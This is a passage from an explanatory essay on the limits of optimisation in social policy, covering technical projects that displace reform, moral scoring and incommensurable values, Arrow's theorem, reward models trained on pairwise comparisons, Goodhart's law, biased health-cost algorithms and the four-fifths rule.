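| Money moves | The council pays for the list out of the building budget | Accounts show the transfer, and the council would otherwise have spent the money on building |
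| Public support falls | Voters hear about the list and think the city has evictions under control | In a randomised experiment, people who hear about the list support rent reform less than people who don't |
| The problem changes to fit the tool | The city's aim changes from "fewer evictions" to "the right families get the places" | Officials drop the old aim after the tool arrives, while officials in similar places keep it |

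Attention is the easiest to measure and perhaps the easiest to misread. Newspapers and councils have limited time, but the total they give to housing can change. A scandal about the list might bring in reporters who had never written about evictions. Some of them might then write about rents, and a count of articles about algorithms would leave those articles out.

Whether a technical project takes money from social reform depends on where the funds came from. If a foundation gives the city $200,000 for data analysis only, turning the money down won't build any homes. But the project may still take officials' time away from the building programme, which would set the programme back even if its budget stayed the same.

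Researchers can test the effect on public support most directly, because they can randomly choose who hears about a technical solution. However, people's survey answers may not match how they vote or what they campaign for.

The fourth possibility is harder to detect. Selbst and colleagues borrow an idea from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how technologies win acceptance. People sometimes settle a dispute through "closure by redefinition of the problem", which means changing the problem to fit a solution they already have. Selbst and colleagues worry that designers will do this with fairness. If designers agree that a system is fair whenever it satisfies a mathematical definition, they may consider the matter closed even though people are still treated unfairly. Attention and funding could both rise while this happened, so a study that measured only those would find no displacement.

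### Four ways computing can help reform

Abebe and colleagues give their own example of what the critics fear. An algorithm that equalises a college's offers across demographic groups could substitute for the harder work of improving schools in poor neighbourhoods. But they also describe four ways computing can help people who want larger reforms, and a danger in each.

Computing can help diagnose a problem. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis programs and found that they performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements. Further research and advocacy led some governments to question, limit or ban facial recognition. But people may aim at the measure instead of the problem. For example, American regulators treat it as a warning sign of discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than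 80% of the rate for another. If 50% of men pass a hiring test, at least 40% of women should too. Some employers now enforce this ratio strictly and neglect other kinds of discrimination. Abebe and colleagues also warn that diagnosing a problem doesn't solve it, since people have understood the extent of homelessness for years without agreeing to do enough about it.

The facial analysis study is a good test of Powles and Nissenbaum's argument because both sides can cite it as evidence. Companies responded to the study by making their products more accurate, as Powles and Nissenbaum had feared. But the study also helped campaigners who wanted to restrict the technology regardless of its accuracy. To decide which effect was larger, we would need to know how many cities would have passed bans without the study.

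Computing also forces people to define a problem, and the case for written objectives depends on this role. Abebe and colleagues add that the struggle over a definition can produce new kinds of evidence. Some activists who object to bail risk scores are also trying to measure the community support an accused person has, so that courts can consider evidence in the person's favour. The danger is that formal models often score individuals, which directs moral attention to those individuals rather than to the system they are in. In 1979 the social scientist Donald Campbell urged researchers to evaluate "alternative policies" rather than students or welfare recipients. A city could apply this advice by testing whether its rent programme works before it scores the tenants.

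Computing experts can also show what computers can't do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement wanted an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. A group of computing experts told the agency that no computational method could assess this reliably, and it later abandoned the plan. The danger is that officials will respond to this kind of objection by trying to improve the technology. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty noticed this problem in campaigns against surveillance cameras. Opponents argued that the cameras were ineffective, though many would have been even more alarmed by cameras that worked perfectly.

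An efficient allocation can also expose a shortage. If a city assigns its housing places as well as possible and thousands of people are still homeless, officials can no longer blame the way places are assigned. Abebe and colleagues note that after Los Angeles introduced its housing register, the mayor issued a homelessness strategy that drew on it, and funding for low-income housing later rose. This sequence of events can't show that the register caused the increase, just as a later cut wouldn't have shown that the register displaced housing funding.

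A dispute about technology can draw attention to an old injustice. Abebe and colleagues call this synecdoche, after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Their example is Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which is mainly about poverty but probably found more readers because it was about algorithms. The danger is that readers may care only about the algorithms. When the press reported that prisoners in Finland were labelling data to train an AI system, some commentators pointed out that badly paid prison labour was much older than AI. A reader who concluded that training data needed better rules would have missed their point. Eubanks thinks that automated welfare systems have turned large political questions, such as what people owe one another in an unequal society, into questions about efficiency.

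Abebe and colleagues agree with the critics that technical work can draw attention and "political capital" away from other remedies. The two sides differ mainly over whether researchers can avoid this by choosing their projects well. Abebe and colleagues' examples show that computing has sometimes helped people resist a technology or notice an injustice. They chose the examples to illustrate the four roles, so we can't estimate from them how often technical projects help or hinder reform.

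### Projects that never reach use

Many technical projects for social good never reach the people they are meant to help. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that 72% of such projects never leave research and development. In 2025, the team interviewed 26 researchers about 33 projects to find out why, and added five projects of its own. Most of the interviewees were at universities in richer countries.

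The researchers blamed incentives, money and trust more than technical difficulties. Universities reward publications, but a doctoral student may spend months getting a system to work for a charity and have no paper to show for it. One researcher described having to "smuggle" fieldwork into papers about new methods, and adding technical improvements that weren't much use. Charities often lacked the staff to run a system or the money to maintain it. One team spent months trying to get data from a partner before the partner realised it had never collected any. Another team's project was displaced by other technical work when ChatGPT came out and its industry partner turned to generative AI.

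One researcher proposed an AI system to a wildlife conservation organisation. A senior official was enthusiastic, but the rangers were completely opposed to AI. They said they needed better shoes, and better guns because the poachers' were superior. This is an example of displacement only if the organisation could have spent the money on shoes and guns instead. It might have been able to if it was going to pay for the system itself, but not if the money came from a grant for AI research.

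The interviews also point to a burden on partner organisations, whose staff often help with these projects on top of their normal jobs, without extra pay. If ten charities each spend 200 hours on a separate project and seven of the projects are never used, those seven have taken 1,400 hours that the charities could have spent on their clients. A project that fails without publicity is less likely to persuade voters that the problem is under control, though officials can take credit for a project when they announce it, long before anyone knows whether it works.

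Majumdar and colleagues asked researchers, most of whom had had some successful collaborations, what had kept projects from being put to use. They didn't set out to measure displacement, and the partner organisations would be better placed to say what they would have done with the time they spent on the projects. Majumdar and colleagues regard AI as one tool among several, and say that helping marginalised groups also takes better policies and sustained public investment.

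The researchers most often advised starting with something small that the partner can use immediately, such as a simple analysis that answers a question it already has. Starting this way might also show a team early on that its partner needs something non-technical, such as shoes.

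## Whether several values can be put on one scale

Anyone deciding whether rangers should get shoes or software, or whether a city should improve its list or build homes, has to compare benefits of different kinds. People who think moral aims can be written as objectives say that officials make such comparisons whenever they choose, so they may as well write down the weights. Philosophers who think technical and moral goodness differ in kind doubt that a score can represent what morality requires. Part of this dispute is mathematical. A score puts options in a single order from worst to best, so it can exactly represent only a moral view that does the same.

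### Duties rewritten as outcomes

The philosopher James Dreier, quoted in *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011), describes a simple way to turn any moral duty into a ranking of outcomes. It counts whatever matters about an action, according to the moral theory, as part of the outcome. This applies even to a duty not to lie, which doesn't look like a ranking because people who believe in it think that some lies are wrong even when they do good. Dreier and Douglas Portmore have both claimed, with some differences, that every plausible moral theory can be recast as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome.

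Suppose a caseworker could get a family to accept a place by lying about it, and the place would spare the family 4 months without a home. We can score the outcomes like this:

value = months of housing gained − K × lies the caseworker tells

If K is 20, the lie scores −16 and honesty scores 0, so the caseworker should be honest. But the same caseworker should lie to gain a family 21 months. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* suggests, roughly, that an absolute ban can be expressed by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. One lie and two lies then both score minus infinity, so a caseworker who has to tell one lie has no reason, on this score, to avoid a second. A better method is to rank outcomes by the number of lies and compare months only when the lies are equal. Dreier treats absolute prohibitions this way.

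It also matters whose lies the score includes. If it included everyone's, the caseworker ought to lie whenever this would stop two colleagues from lying. Most people who believe in a duty not to lie don't think that, so each caseworker needs a different ranking, based only on their own lies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* points out that moral theories can also be recast in other directions. For example, someone could turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. So even if every duty can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes, it doesn't follow that morality is really about outcomes.

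Brown denies that every moral theory can be recast as consequentialist. He defines a consequentialist theory as one that has a single complete ranking of possible worlds and, in any choice, permits exactly the acts whose outcomes rank highest. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

One condition is that anyone facing the same options gets the same verdict. The duty not to lie does not meet this condition, because I should choose a world in which you lie over one in which I do, and you should choose the reverse. A defender could say that each of us should maximise what is good relative to ourselves, but Brown replies that there is then no single good that everyone should maximise. This matters for the definition of consequentialism but hardly matters to a programmer, who can give each caseworker's software its own score.

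Another condition is that some act is always permitted. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can violate this condition, for example when a caseworker must either lie to a landlord or betray a tenant's confidence. Any complete ranking of finitely many options has at least one at the top, so it can't represent a situation in which every option is wrong. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas aren't plausible.

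The last condition is that if one act is right and another wrong when both are available, the wrong one can't become right while the other is still available. Brown's counterexample is a theory that permits any act producing at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the threshold is 96, so producing 100 is permitted and producing 80 is wrong. If an option producing 60 replaces the one producing 120, the threshold falls to 80 and both are permitted. No single ranking fits both verdicts, because the first requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to rank equally.

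Brown's proof is sound, but it applies only to a single fixed ranking, and software does not have to use one. A program can calculate 80% of the best available score as easily as it can find the best score.

### Rankings made after the verdict

A more practical objection is that the most general recipe in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article requires already knowing which acts are permitted, because it ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) gives an extreme case, a function that equals 1 for what actually happens and 0 for everything else. Whatever happens maximises this function, so nobody can use it to decide what to do. Officials who choose an objective to fit a decision they have already made do something similar.

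A ranking fitted to known verdicts is more useful if it extends to new ones. Lazar, whose test for algorithmic power treats authority as a separate standard, has recast his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory to cases where people don't know all the facts. But the known verdicts may not settle the new ones. Suppose no lie could gain a family more than 12 months. Setting the weight K at either 20 or 1,000 then forbids every lie. Now suppose the caseworker wants to give an assurance that has a 1% chance of amounting to a lie and would gain the family 4 months. The risk subtracts 0.2 months if K is 20 and 10 months if K is 1,000, so the assurance is permitted at 20 but forbidden at 1,000. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the ban on definite lies doesn't settle that.

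W. D. Ross raised a different objection. He thought that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong, so their badness can't explain why breaking one is wrong. Portmore and others reply that agents have a special responsibility for their own acts, which gives them an independent reason to prefer outcomes in which they keep their word. This dispute is about why acts are right or wrong, and it could continue even if both sides agreed about which acts are.

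### Two careers and a pay rise

The moral theories so far have had definite verdicts to fit, but a harder problem arises when neither of two options seems better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks you to imagine a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, described so that neither is better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equal, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other, so they were not equal even though neither was better.

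Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it applies to public choices too. Suppose residents think that keeping hearings in the eviction court is neither better nor worse than housing 20 more families. If they thought the two exactly equal, they would prefer housing 21 families to keeping the hearings, but many people wouldn't.

A sceptic might say that one career is better and we just can't tell. Chang replies with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You may find that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be missing about your own taste. This is persuasive about drinks, but the sceptic can still say that people are often ignorant about which career or policy is better. Chang also describes a hiring committee that has studied two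 philosophers' work thoroughly and has positive evidence that neither is more talented. It is easier for the sceptic to say that this committee is wrong than that you are wrong about your own taste.

Those who accept the argument disagree about what it shows. Joseph Raz, who used the example of a lawyer and a clarinettist, concluded that the careers are incomparable. Chang thinks they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly less creative than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang doubts that one small change could make comparable artists incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.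 Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". One could similarly argue that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, and conclude that a single grain is a heap.

John Broome thinks vagueness explains all these cases. In "Incommensurateness Is Vagueness", a chapter in a 2022 volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he treats "better" as a vague word with many possible precise meanings. One thing is definitely better than another if it is better on all of them. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain one day and accepts a definitely worse, more dangerous one the next. If staying is incomparable with both routes, it is hard to say he did anything wrong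 on either day. But on any precise meaning of "better", either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route. Broome concludes that the student definitely made a wrong choice, though there may be no answer to which one it was.

This is an advantage of Broome's view if you share his intuition that the student went wrong. A council that refuses to give up court hearings to house 21 families, then gives up the same hearings to house 19, seems to have made a similar mistake. But someone who believes in incomparability can reply that a series of permissible choices sometimes turns out badly. Broome also admits there are counterexamples to a principle he once used to argue that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability.

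### Sets of functions that have to agree

A utility function gives every option a number, so that one option is at least as good as another exactly when its number is at least as high. Because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher, no utility function can represent a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. This is a theorem, but whether real values leave any pairs unranked is disputed.

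A set of functions can represent such a ranking. Suppose the invented city's councillors agree only that λ, the number of prevented evictions worth one month of housing, is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The value of a place is then:

| Family | Value if λ = 0.4 | Value if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Serious illness | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Landlord is emptying the building | 0.18 | 0.22 |
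| Low risk | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Suppose one place counts as at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high in both columns. The first two groups then rank above the rest, but neither ranks above the other. Now suppose extra support lets each place for a family with an illness avoid 1.05 months of homelessness instead of 1. The value of such a place rises to 0.52 in one column and 0.73 in the other. It is better than before but still neither better nor worse than a place for a job-loss family, like the legal career after the pay rise.

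*Representing preorders with injective monotones* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2021) gives a simple way to represent any transitive ranking with a set of numerical functions, even one that leaves some pairs of options unranked. A ranking is transitive if x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. For each option x, define a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as x and 0 to the rest. If y is at least as good as z, then y gets a 1 from every function that gives z a 1. If y is not at least as good as z, the function defined for z gives z a 1 and y a 0. So y is at least as good as z exactly when y's score is at least as high as z's on every function.

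*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete ranking of this kind as the comparisons on which several complete rankings all agree. This interpretation fits Broome's view, in which each precise meaning of "better" gives a complete ranking. It also fits the view of Raz, who would say that neither option is better when the complete rankings disagree. It can't fully express Chang's view, because options on a par and incomparable options both come out as unranked.

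The set of functions may have to be large. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that such a set exists under surprisingly weak conditions, unless it has to be finite. If the options involve risk, each function should also value a gamble at the average value of its possible results. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, show that the usual conditions guarantee a set of such functions when there are only finitely many possible results, but don't always do so otherwise. They also note that the founders of expected utility theory doubted completeness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern called the assumption "very dubious", and Robert Aumann found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

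Using only one of several possible measures can settle a question without anyone noticing. Suppose three people share an income either 60:20:20 or 50:40:10. An old test, which Hack and colleagues trace to the economists Max Lorenz and Hugh Dalton among others, counts a distribution as more equal if you can reach it by transfers from richer people to poorer ones. Neither distribution can be reached from the other this way, because the richest person has more in the first and the poorest has less in the second. Yet the first is more equal by Shannon entropy (0.950 to 0.943), while the second is more equal by the sum of the squared shares (0.42 to 0.44), where a lower total means more equality. Both measures respond correctly to every transfer from richer to poorer. Optimising a measure like these always finds an option that no other beats on the transfer test, but Hack and colleagues show that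 it may miss other options that are also unbeaten.

### Giving one value strict priority

A ranking can compare every pair of options and still have no utility function. Suppose the council cares about tenants' privacy, measured by any number from 0 to 1, and months of housing. It prefers any gain in privacy, however small, to any number of extra months, and considers months only when privacy is equal. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function can represent such a ranking.

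The proof assumes that there is such a function, u, and derives a contradiction:

1. For every level of privacy p, one month is better than none, so u(p, 1) is greater than u(p, 0). There is a gap between these two numbers, and every gap contains a fraction. Pick one.
2. If q is a higher level of privacy than p, then u(q, 0) is greater than u(p, 1), because privacy comes first. So the gap for q lies entirely above the gap for p, and the two fractions are different.
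3. Every level of privacy therefore has its own fraction. But mathematicians can put all the fractions in an infinite list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every number from 0 to 1. There aren't enough fractions.

The difficulty comes from the infinitely many levels of privacy. With finitely many options, any complete and transitive ranking has a utility function, which can assign each option the number of options it is at least as good as. The council's ranking of infinitely many options still has a set of utility functions because, as *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) notes, a complete ranking can have such a set even when it has no single function.

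Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a programmer can still express a strict priority as a single score, despite Debreu's result. If the city records privacy in thousandths and no policy provides more than 100 months, it can use the score 101,000p + m, which makes each thousandth worth 101 months. But the score can fail to keep this priority when outcomes are uncertain. A 50% chance of one more thousandth is worth only 50.5 months, so a program that maximises the expected score will choose a certain 60 months instead. A higher weight makes this rarer, but with any finite weight, a small enough chance of more privacy is worth less than a month of housing. The city could instead compare expected privacy first and months second, as a directory sorts people by surname and then by first name. It would then have to give up any number of months for even the smallest chance of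 more privacy, and few people value anything that highly.

### From values to persons

People can be as hard to put on one scale as values. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn each person's ranking of three or more options into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. He wanted a rule to meet four conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
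- If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No one person's strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule for a finite group of two or more people meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, can fail to give a transitive ranking. Suppose a third of residents rank building first, the list second and a tax cut third. Another third rank the list first, the tax cut second and building third. The rest rank the tax cut first, building second and the list third. A two-to-one majority then prefers building to the list, the list to the tax cut, and the tax cut to building.

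Awarding points avoids these cycles but breaks the third condition. Suppose three residents rank the list first, building second and the tax cut last, while two rank building first, the tax cut second and the list last. With two points for first place and one for second, building wins with 7 points, the list gets 6 and the tax cut 2. But if the council drops the tax cut, the list beats building by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

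Arrow's proof also applies if the rankings come from criteria instead of people. A city that ranks policies separately by cost, privacy and housing, and keeps only the order of the policies on each, faces Arrow's problem even if only one person is deciding.

Amartya Sen's response, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), was to use more information than rankings. Rankings don't show how much better off one person is than another, or whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough if we still can't compare people. Suppose policy X gives Ana 4 units of welfare and Ben 3, while Y gives Ana 2 and Ben 6. Y has the higher total, but X leaves the worse-off person with more. If we measure Ana's welfare in units a third as large, her scores become 12 and 6. Now X has the higher total and Y leaves the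 worse-off person with more, although only the units have changed.

Adding up welfare makes sense if we can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, and putting the worst-off first makes sense if we can compare how well off people are. Sen also allowed partial comparisons. We may be sure that one person's loss is between half and twice as important as another's gain without knowing the exact figure. This gives a range of possible weights and an incomplete ranking, as the councillors' range for λ did.

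Arrow proved his result, and Sen proved that measuring strength of preference is not enough to avoid it. People still disagree about whether they can compare one another's welfare, and how precisely. Von Wright was unsure whether one could compare the harms to two wounded men. But someone who rejects every such comparison can't say much about policy. Brown describes a theory that forbids an option only if another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Almost every real policy makes someone worse off, so this theory would forbid almost nothing.

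### Training on a single reward

Developers often train chatbots with one number. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict the comparisons. In a common version, the chance that someone prefers answer x to answer y is:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Here r is the reward. Equal rewards predict an even split, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high rewards.

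Suppose people are evenly split between a blunt answer and a kind one. Correcting a spelling mistake in the blunt answer leaves them evenly split, but 90% prefer the corrected blunt answer to the original. No set of rewards can fit all three results, because the two even splits require all three answers to have the same reward, and equal rewards can't produce the 90% preference. If the developer has the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards predict that 76% will prefer the corrected blunt answer to the original and that 64% will prefer it to the kind one. The chatbot therefore learns to be blunt because of a spelling correction, and would have learned to be kind if the correction had been made to the kind answer instead.

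An even split could mean that each person finds the answers hard to compare, or that half the people strongly prefer kindness and half strongly prefer bluntness. The reward model treats both problems as a tie, though they are different.

It also has the same weakness as awarding points. If people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards rank answers by how many comparisons they win. Suppose the five residents above were the judges and the three policies were the answers. Building would win 7 of its 10 comparisons and the list 6, so building would get the higher reward, although most of the judges preferred the list.

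Kloumann and Tygert argue that a single number should not be the only objective when a system has to deal with people. One of their examples is a result by the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein, who showed that when you estimate three or more unrelated averages, you can reduce the total squared error by letting each estimate depend on data about the others. Kloumann and Tygert find this bizarre and blame the use of one total. But the combined estimates are better if you care about the total, so the example is a warning only to someone who needs each individual estimate to be good, such as a city that owes each district an accurate figure. Kloumann and Tygert accept that a simple score may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. For harder cases, they recommend setting boundaries and reacting quickly when something goes wrong, as legal systems do.

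None of the theorems prevents a system with a single reward from behaving well. It can still choose an option that nothing beats, but it can't show that other options were equally defensible. A system with several functions could act where they agree and refer other decisions to people. With λ between 0.4 and 0.6, the city's software could rule out the 800 families in the lower two groups and ask the council to choose between the 100 job-loss families and the 100 families with an illness. It would have to refer more choices to the council if the range of λ were wider.

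In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues object that utility functions neglect that values may be incommensurable. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people concerned should negotiate those standards. A tutoring system, for example, might have to tell pupils about their mistakes even if they would rather hear praise, without anyone giving honesty or pleasure a number. But a tutor should also avoid discouraging a pupil who is about to give up, and when these standards conflict, somebody still has to decide between them.

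## How a measure comes to replace the aim it stood for

Even when officials agree on what they value, they usually have to work with numbers that somebody already collects. Suppose the invented city's council wants people to spend fewer nights without a home. It can't count everyone who sleeps in a car, but shelters record who stays each night, so officials adopt shelter nights as their measure. The mayor then promises to cut shelter nights by 20%. Shelter managers, whose budgets depend on keeping that promise, start turning people away. A few years later, new staff at the housing office describe their job as reducing shelter nights, and nobody there asks about people who sleep in cars any more.

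Before the promise, people spent 10,000 nights a year in shelters and 4,000 in cars. Afterwards they spent 8,000 in shelters and 6,500 in cars. The mayor kept the promise, but the total rose by 500 nights.

Three things went wrong here, and any of them could have happened alone. The shelter records left out cars from the start. The managers gained a reason to lower the number by any means. The staff came to treat the number as the aim, so they stopped looking for signs that it was misleading.

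### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He was thinking of monetary policy, where economists had found steady relationships between the amount of money in the economy and other quantities, but these broke down when governments tried to use them to set policy. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

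The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Abebe and colleagues treat Goodhart's and Campbell's laws as names for one phenomenon, but Campbell's also covers harm to the activity being measured. If teachers drill their pupils in old exam papers, the exam results will reveal less about what the pupils know, as Goodhart's law predicts. Campbell's law also predicts that the pupils will learn less, because the drilling takes up lesson time.

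### Noise, then gaming

A high score can mislead even if nobody aims at it. Suppose an inspector scores schools on how much their pupils learn, and each score is partly luck:

score = true value + noise

Let the true values and the noise be independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The inspector picks out a school that scored 3. Its true value and its noise add up to 3, and nothing distinguishes them statistically, so on average each contributes half. The school's expected true value is 1.5. If the inspector tested it again, the expected score would also be 1.5. For bell curves in general:

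expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

If the variance of the noise were three times that of the true values, a school that scored 3 would have an expected true value of only 0.75.

The inspector should still prefer a school that scored 3 to one that scored 2, as long as the noise has the same variance for both. But small schools tend to have noisier results. If the noise in a small school's score has a variance of 8, a score of 4.5 gives an expected true value of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the larger school. Choosing the small school for its higher score would repeat the mistake of Markowitz's investors, which is one of the six problems of optimisation that Laufer and colleagues list.

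Now suppose half the schools, chosen at random, drill their pupils in a way that adds 2 points to the score and teaches them nothing. If a school that scored 3 didn't drill, its expected true value is 1.5. If it did, it would otherwise have scored 1, and its expected true value is 0.5. When the inspector looks for high scores, about 88% of the schools found with a score of 3 will have drilled, because drilling makes that score much more likely. The average true value of all the schools that scored 3 is about 0.6.

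If drilling also reduces what pupils really learn by one point, a school that would have scored 3 without drilling now scores 4, while its expected true value falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If the weakest schools drill the most, they can hide the gap between themselves and the best schools, and any remaining variation in scores is due only to luck.

### The cost of care and the need for it

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the American algorithms that choose patients for extra care by their predicted costs. The algorithm didn't use race. The study used the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital, which automatically identified the top 3% by predicted cost for its programme.

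The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But at the score that qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients had generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than equally ill white patients, partly because poverty and distrust of doctors had kept some Black patients from getting care. The algorithm therefore scored people who got less care as if they needed less.

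The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

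Journalists identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, and in October 2019 New York's regulators demanded that the group investigate the algorithm. In 2021 several of the researchers published an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organisations to write down what each of their algorithms should predict and what it actually predicts. The 84% figure comes from a test on stored data, so it doesn't show how many hospitals changed their systems or whether more of the sickest patients then got help.

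The hospital used the cost data it had, and nobody gamed the measure. A count of patients' recorded conditions worked better, but it is also a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so people who rarely see a doctor still look healthier than they are. The count also measures how ill patients are rather than how much the programme would help them.

### The four-fifths rule

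A measure is harder to replace once people have learned to use it as a pass mark. In 1978 four American agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The rule is a warning sign, but some employers now enforce it strictly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the agencies generally regard a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact", but according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, the rule is "not intended as a legal definition".

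Watkins, McKenna and Chen explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the rule. Two hypothetical employers illustrate why. A small firm hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, a ratio of 60%, so it fails the rule, although the gap could easily be chance. A large firm hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, a ratio of 82%, so it passes, although chance could hardly produce a gap of 900 people. The result also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 92%, which satisfies the rule, but women fail five times as often as men.

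An employer can also meet the rule without changing whom it hires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer hires 50 men and 30 women. Women's hiring rate is then 60% of men's. If the employer had discouraged 25 of the women it rejected from applying, it would have hired 30 of 75 women, or 40%. That is 80% of the men's rate, which meets the rule.

Computer scientists spread the 80% threshold further. Watkins and colleagues trace this to a 2015 paper that defined "disparate impact", the legal term for a practice that falls more heavily on one group, as a ratio of 0.8 or less in any yes-or-no decision. Six of the seven fairness toolkits they examined came with a suggested threshold of 80%. In one of them, Aequitas, an audit would "pass" if the ratio was between 80% and 125%, even for measures the rule had never covered, such as false positive rates. Several toolkits included a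 technique for altering the data until the ratio met the threshold. Microsoft's Fairlearn had no suggested threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one, saw 80% in IBM's toolkit and used that.

They count more than 600,000 downloads of these toolkits and find this concerning. But Fairlearn accounted for over half of them, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the number as a pass mark.

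The US government has since used a version of Goodhart's argument against the Guidelines as a whole. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to improve their figures. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which faced a possible lawsuit if it used the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Office concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, though it doesn't single out the four-fifths rule.

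The opinion also rejects the Guidelines' method for judging whether a hiring test is any good. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose test produces a gap must show that the test is related to job performance, and one type of study has 34 essential items of documentation. The Office would presume that most tests are related to the job and leave employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. By contrast, Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, holds that the legal question for any screening device should be "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, thinks the question matters more now that software scores résumés.

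Someone who agrees with the Office that employers aim for the ratio could still want them to validate their tests. The Office replies that validation is so burdensome that it also pushes employers towards deciding by race. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders argue that the Supreme Court has never found the conflict with equal protection that the Office relies on. The federal personnel agency, OPM, has already issued a rule removing the Guidelines from its regulations, and the National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to take final action in November 2026 on rescinding its own version.

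### Value capture

Employers who try to meet a ratio may know that it isn't the same as fairness. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen writes about people who lose sight of the difference between a measure and the aim it stands for. One of his relatives went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

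He defines value capture as what happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their decisions. A person who counts steps for their health, and would stop if their knees began to hurt, has not been captured, because they still judge the number by whether it serves their health. But people can be captured without changing what they say they value. An academic may sincerely claim to care about truth and still judge every article by its journal's rank.

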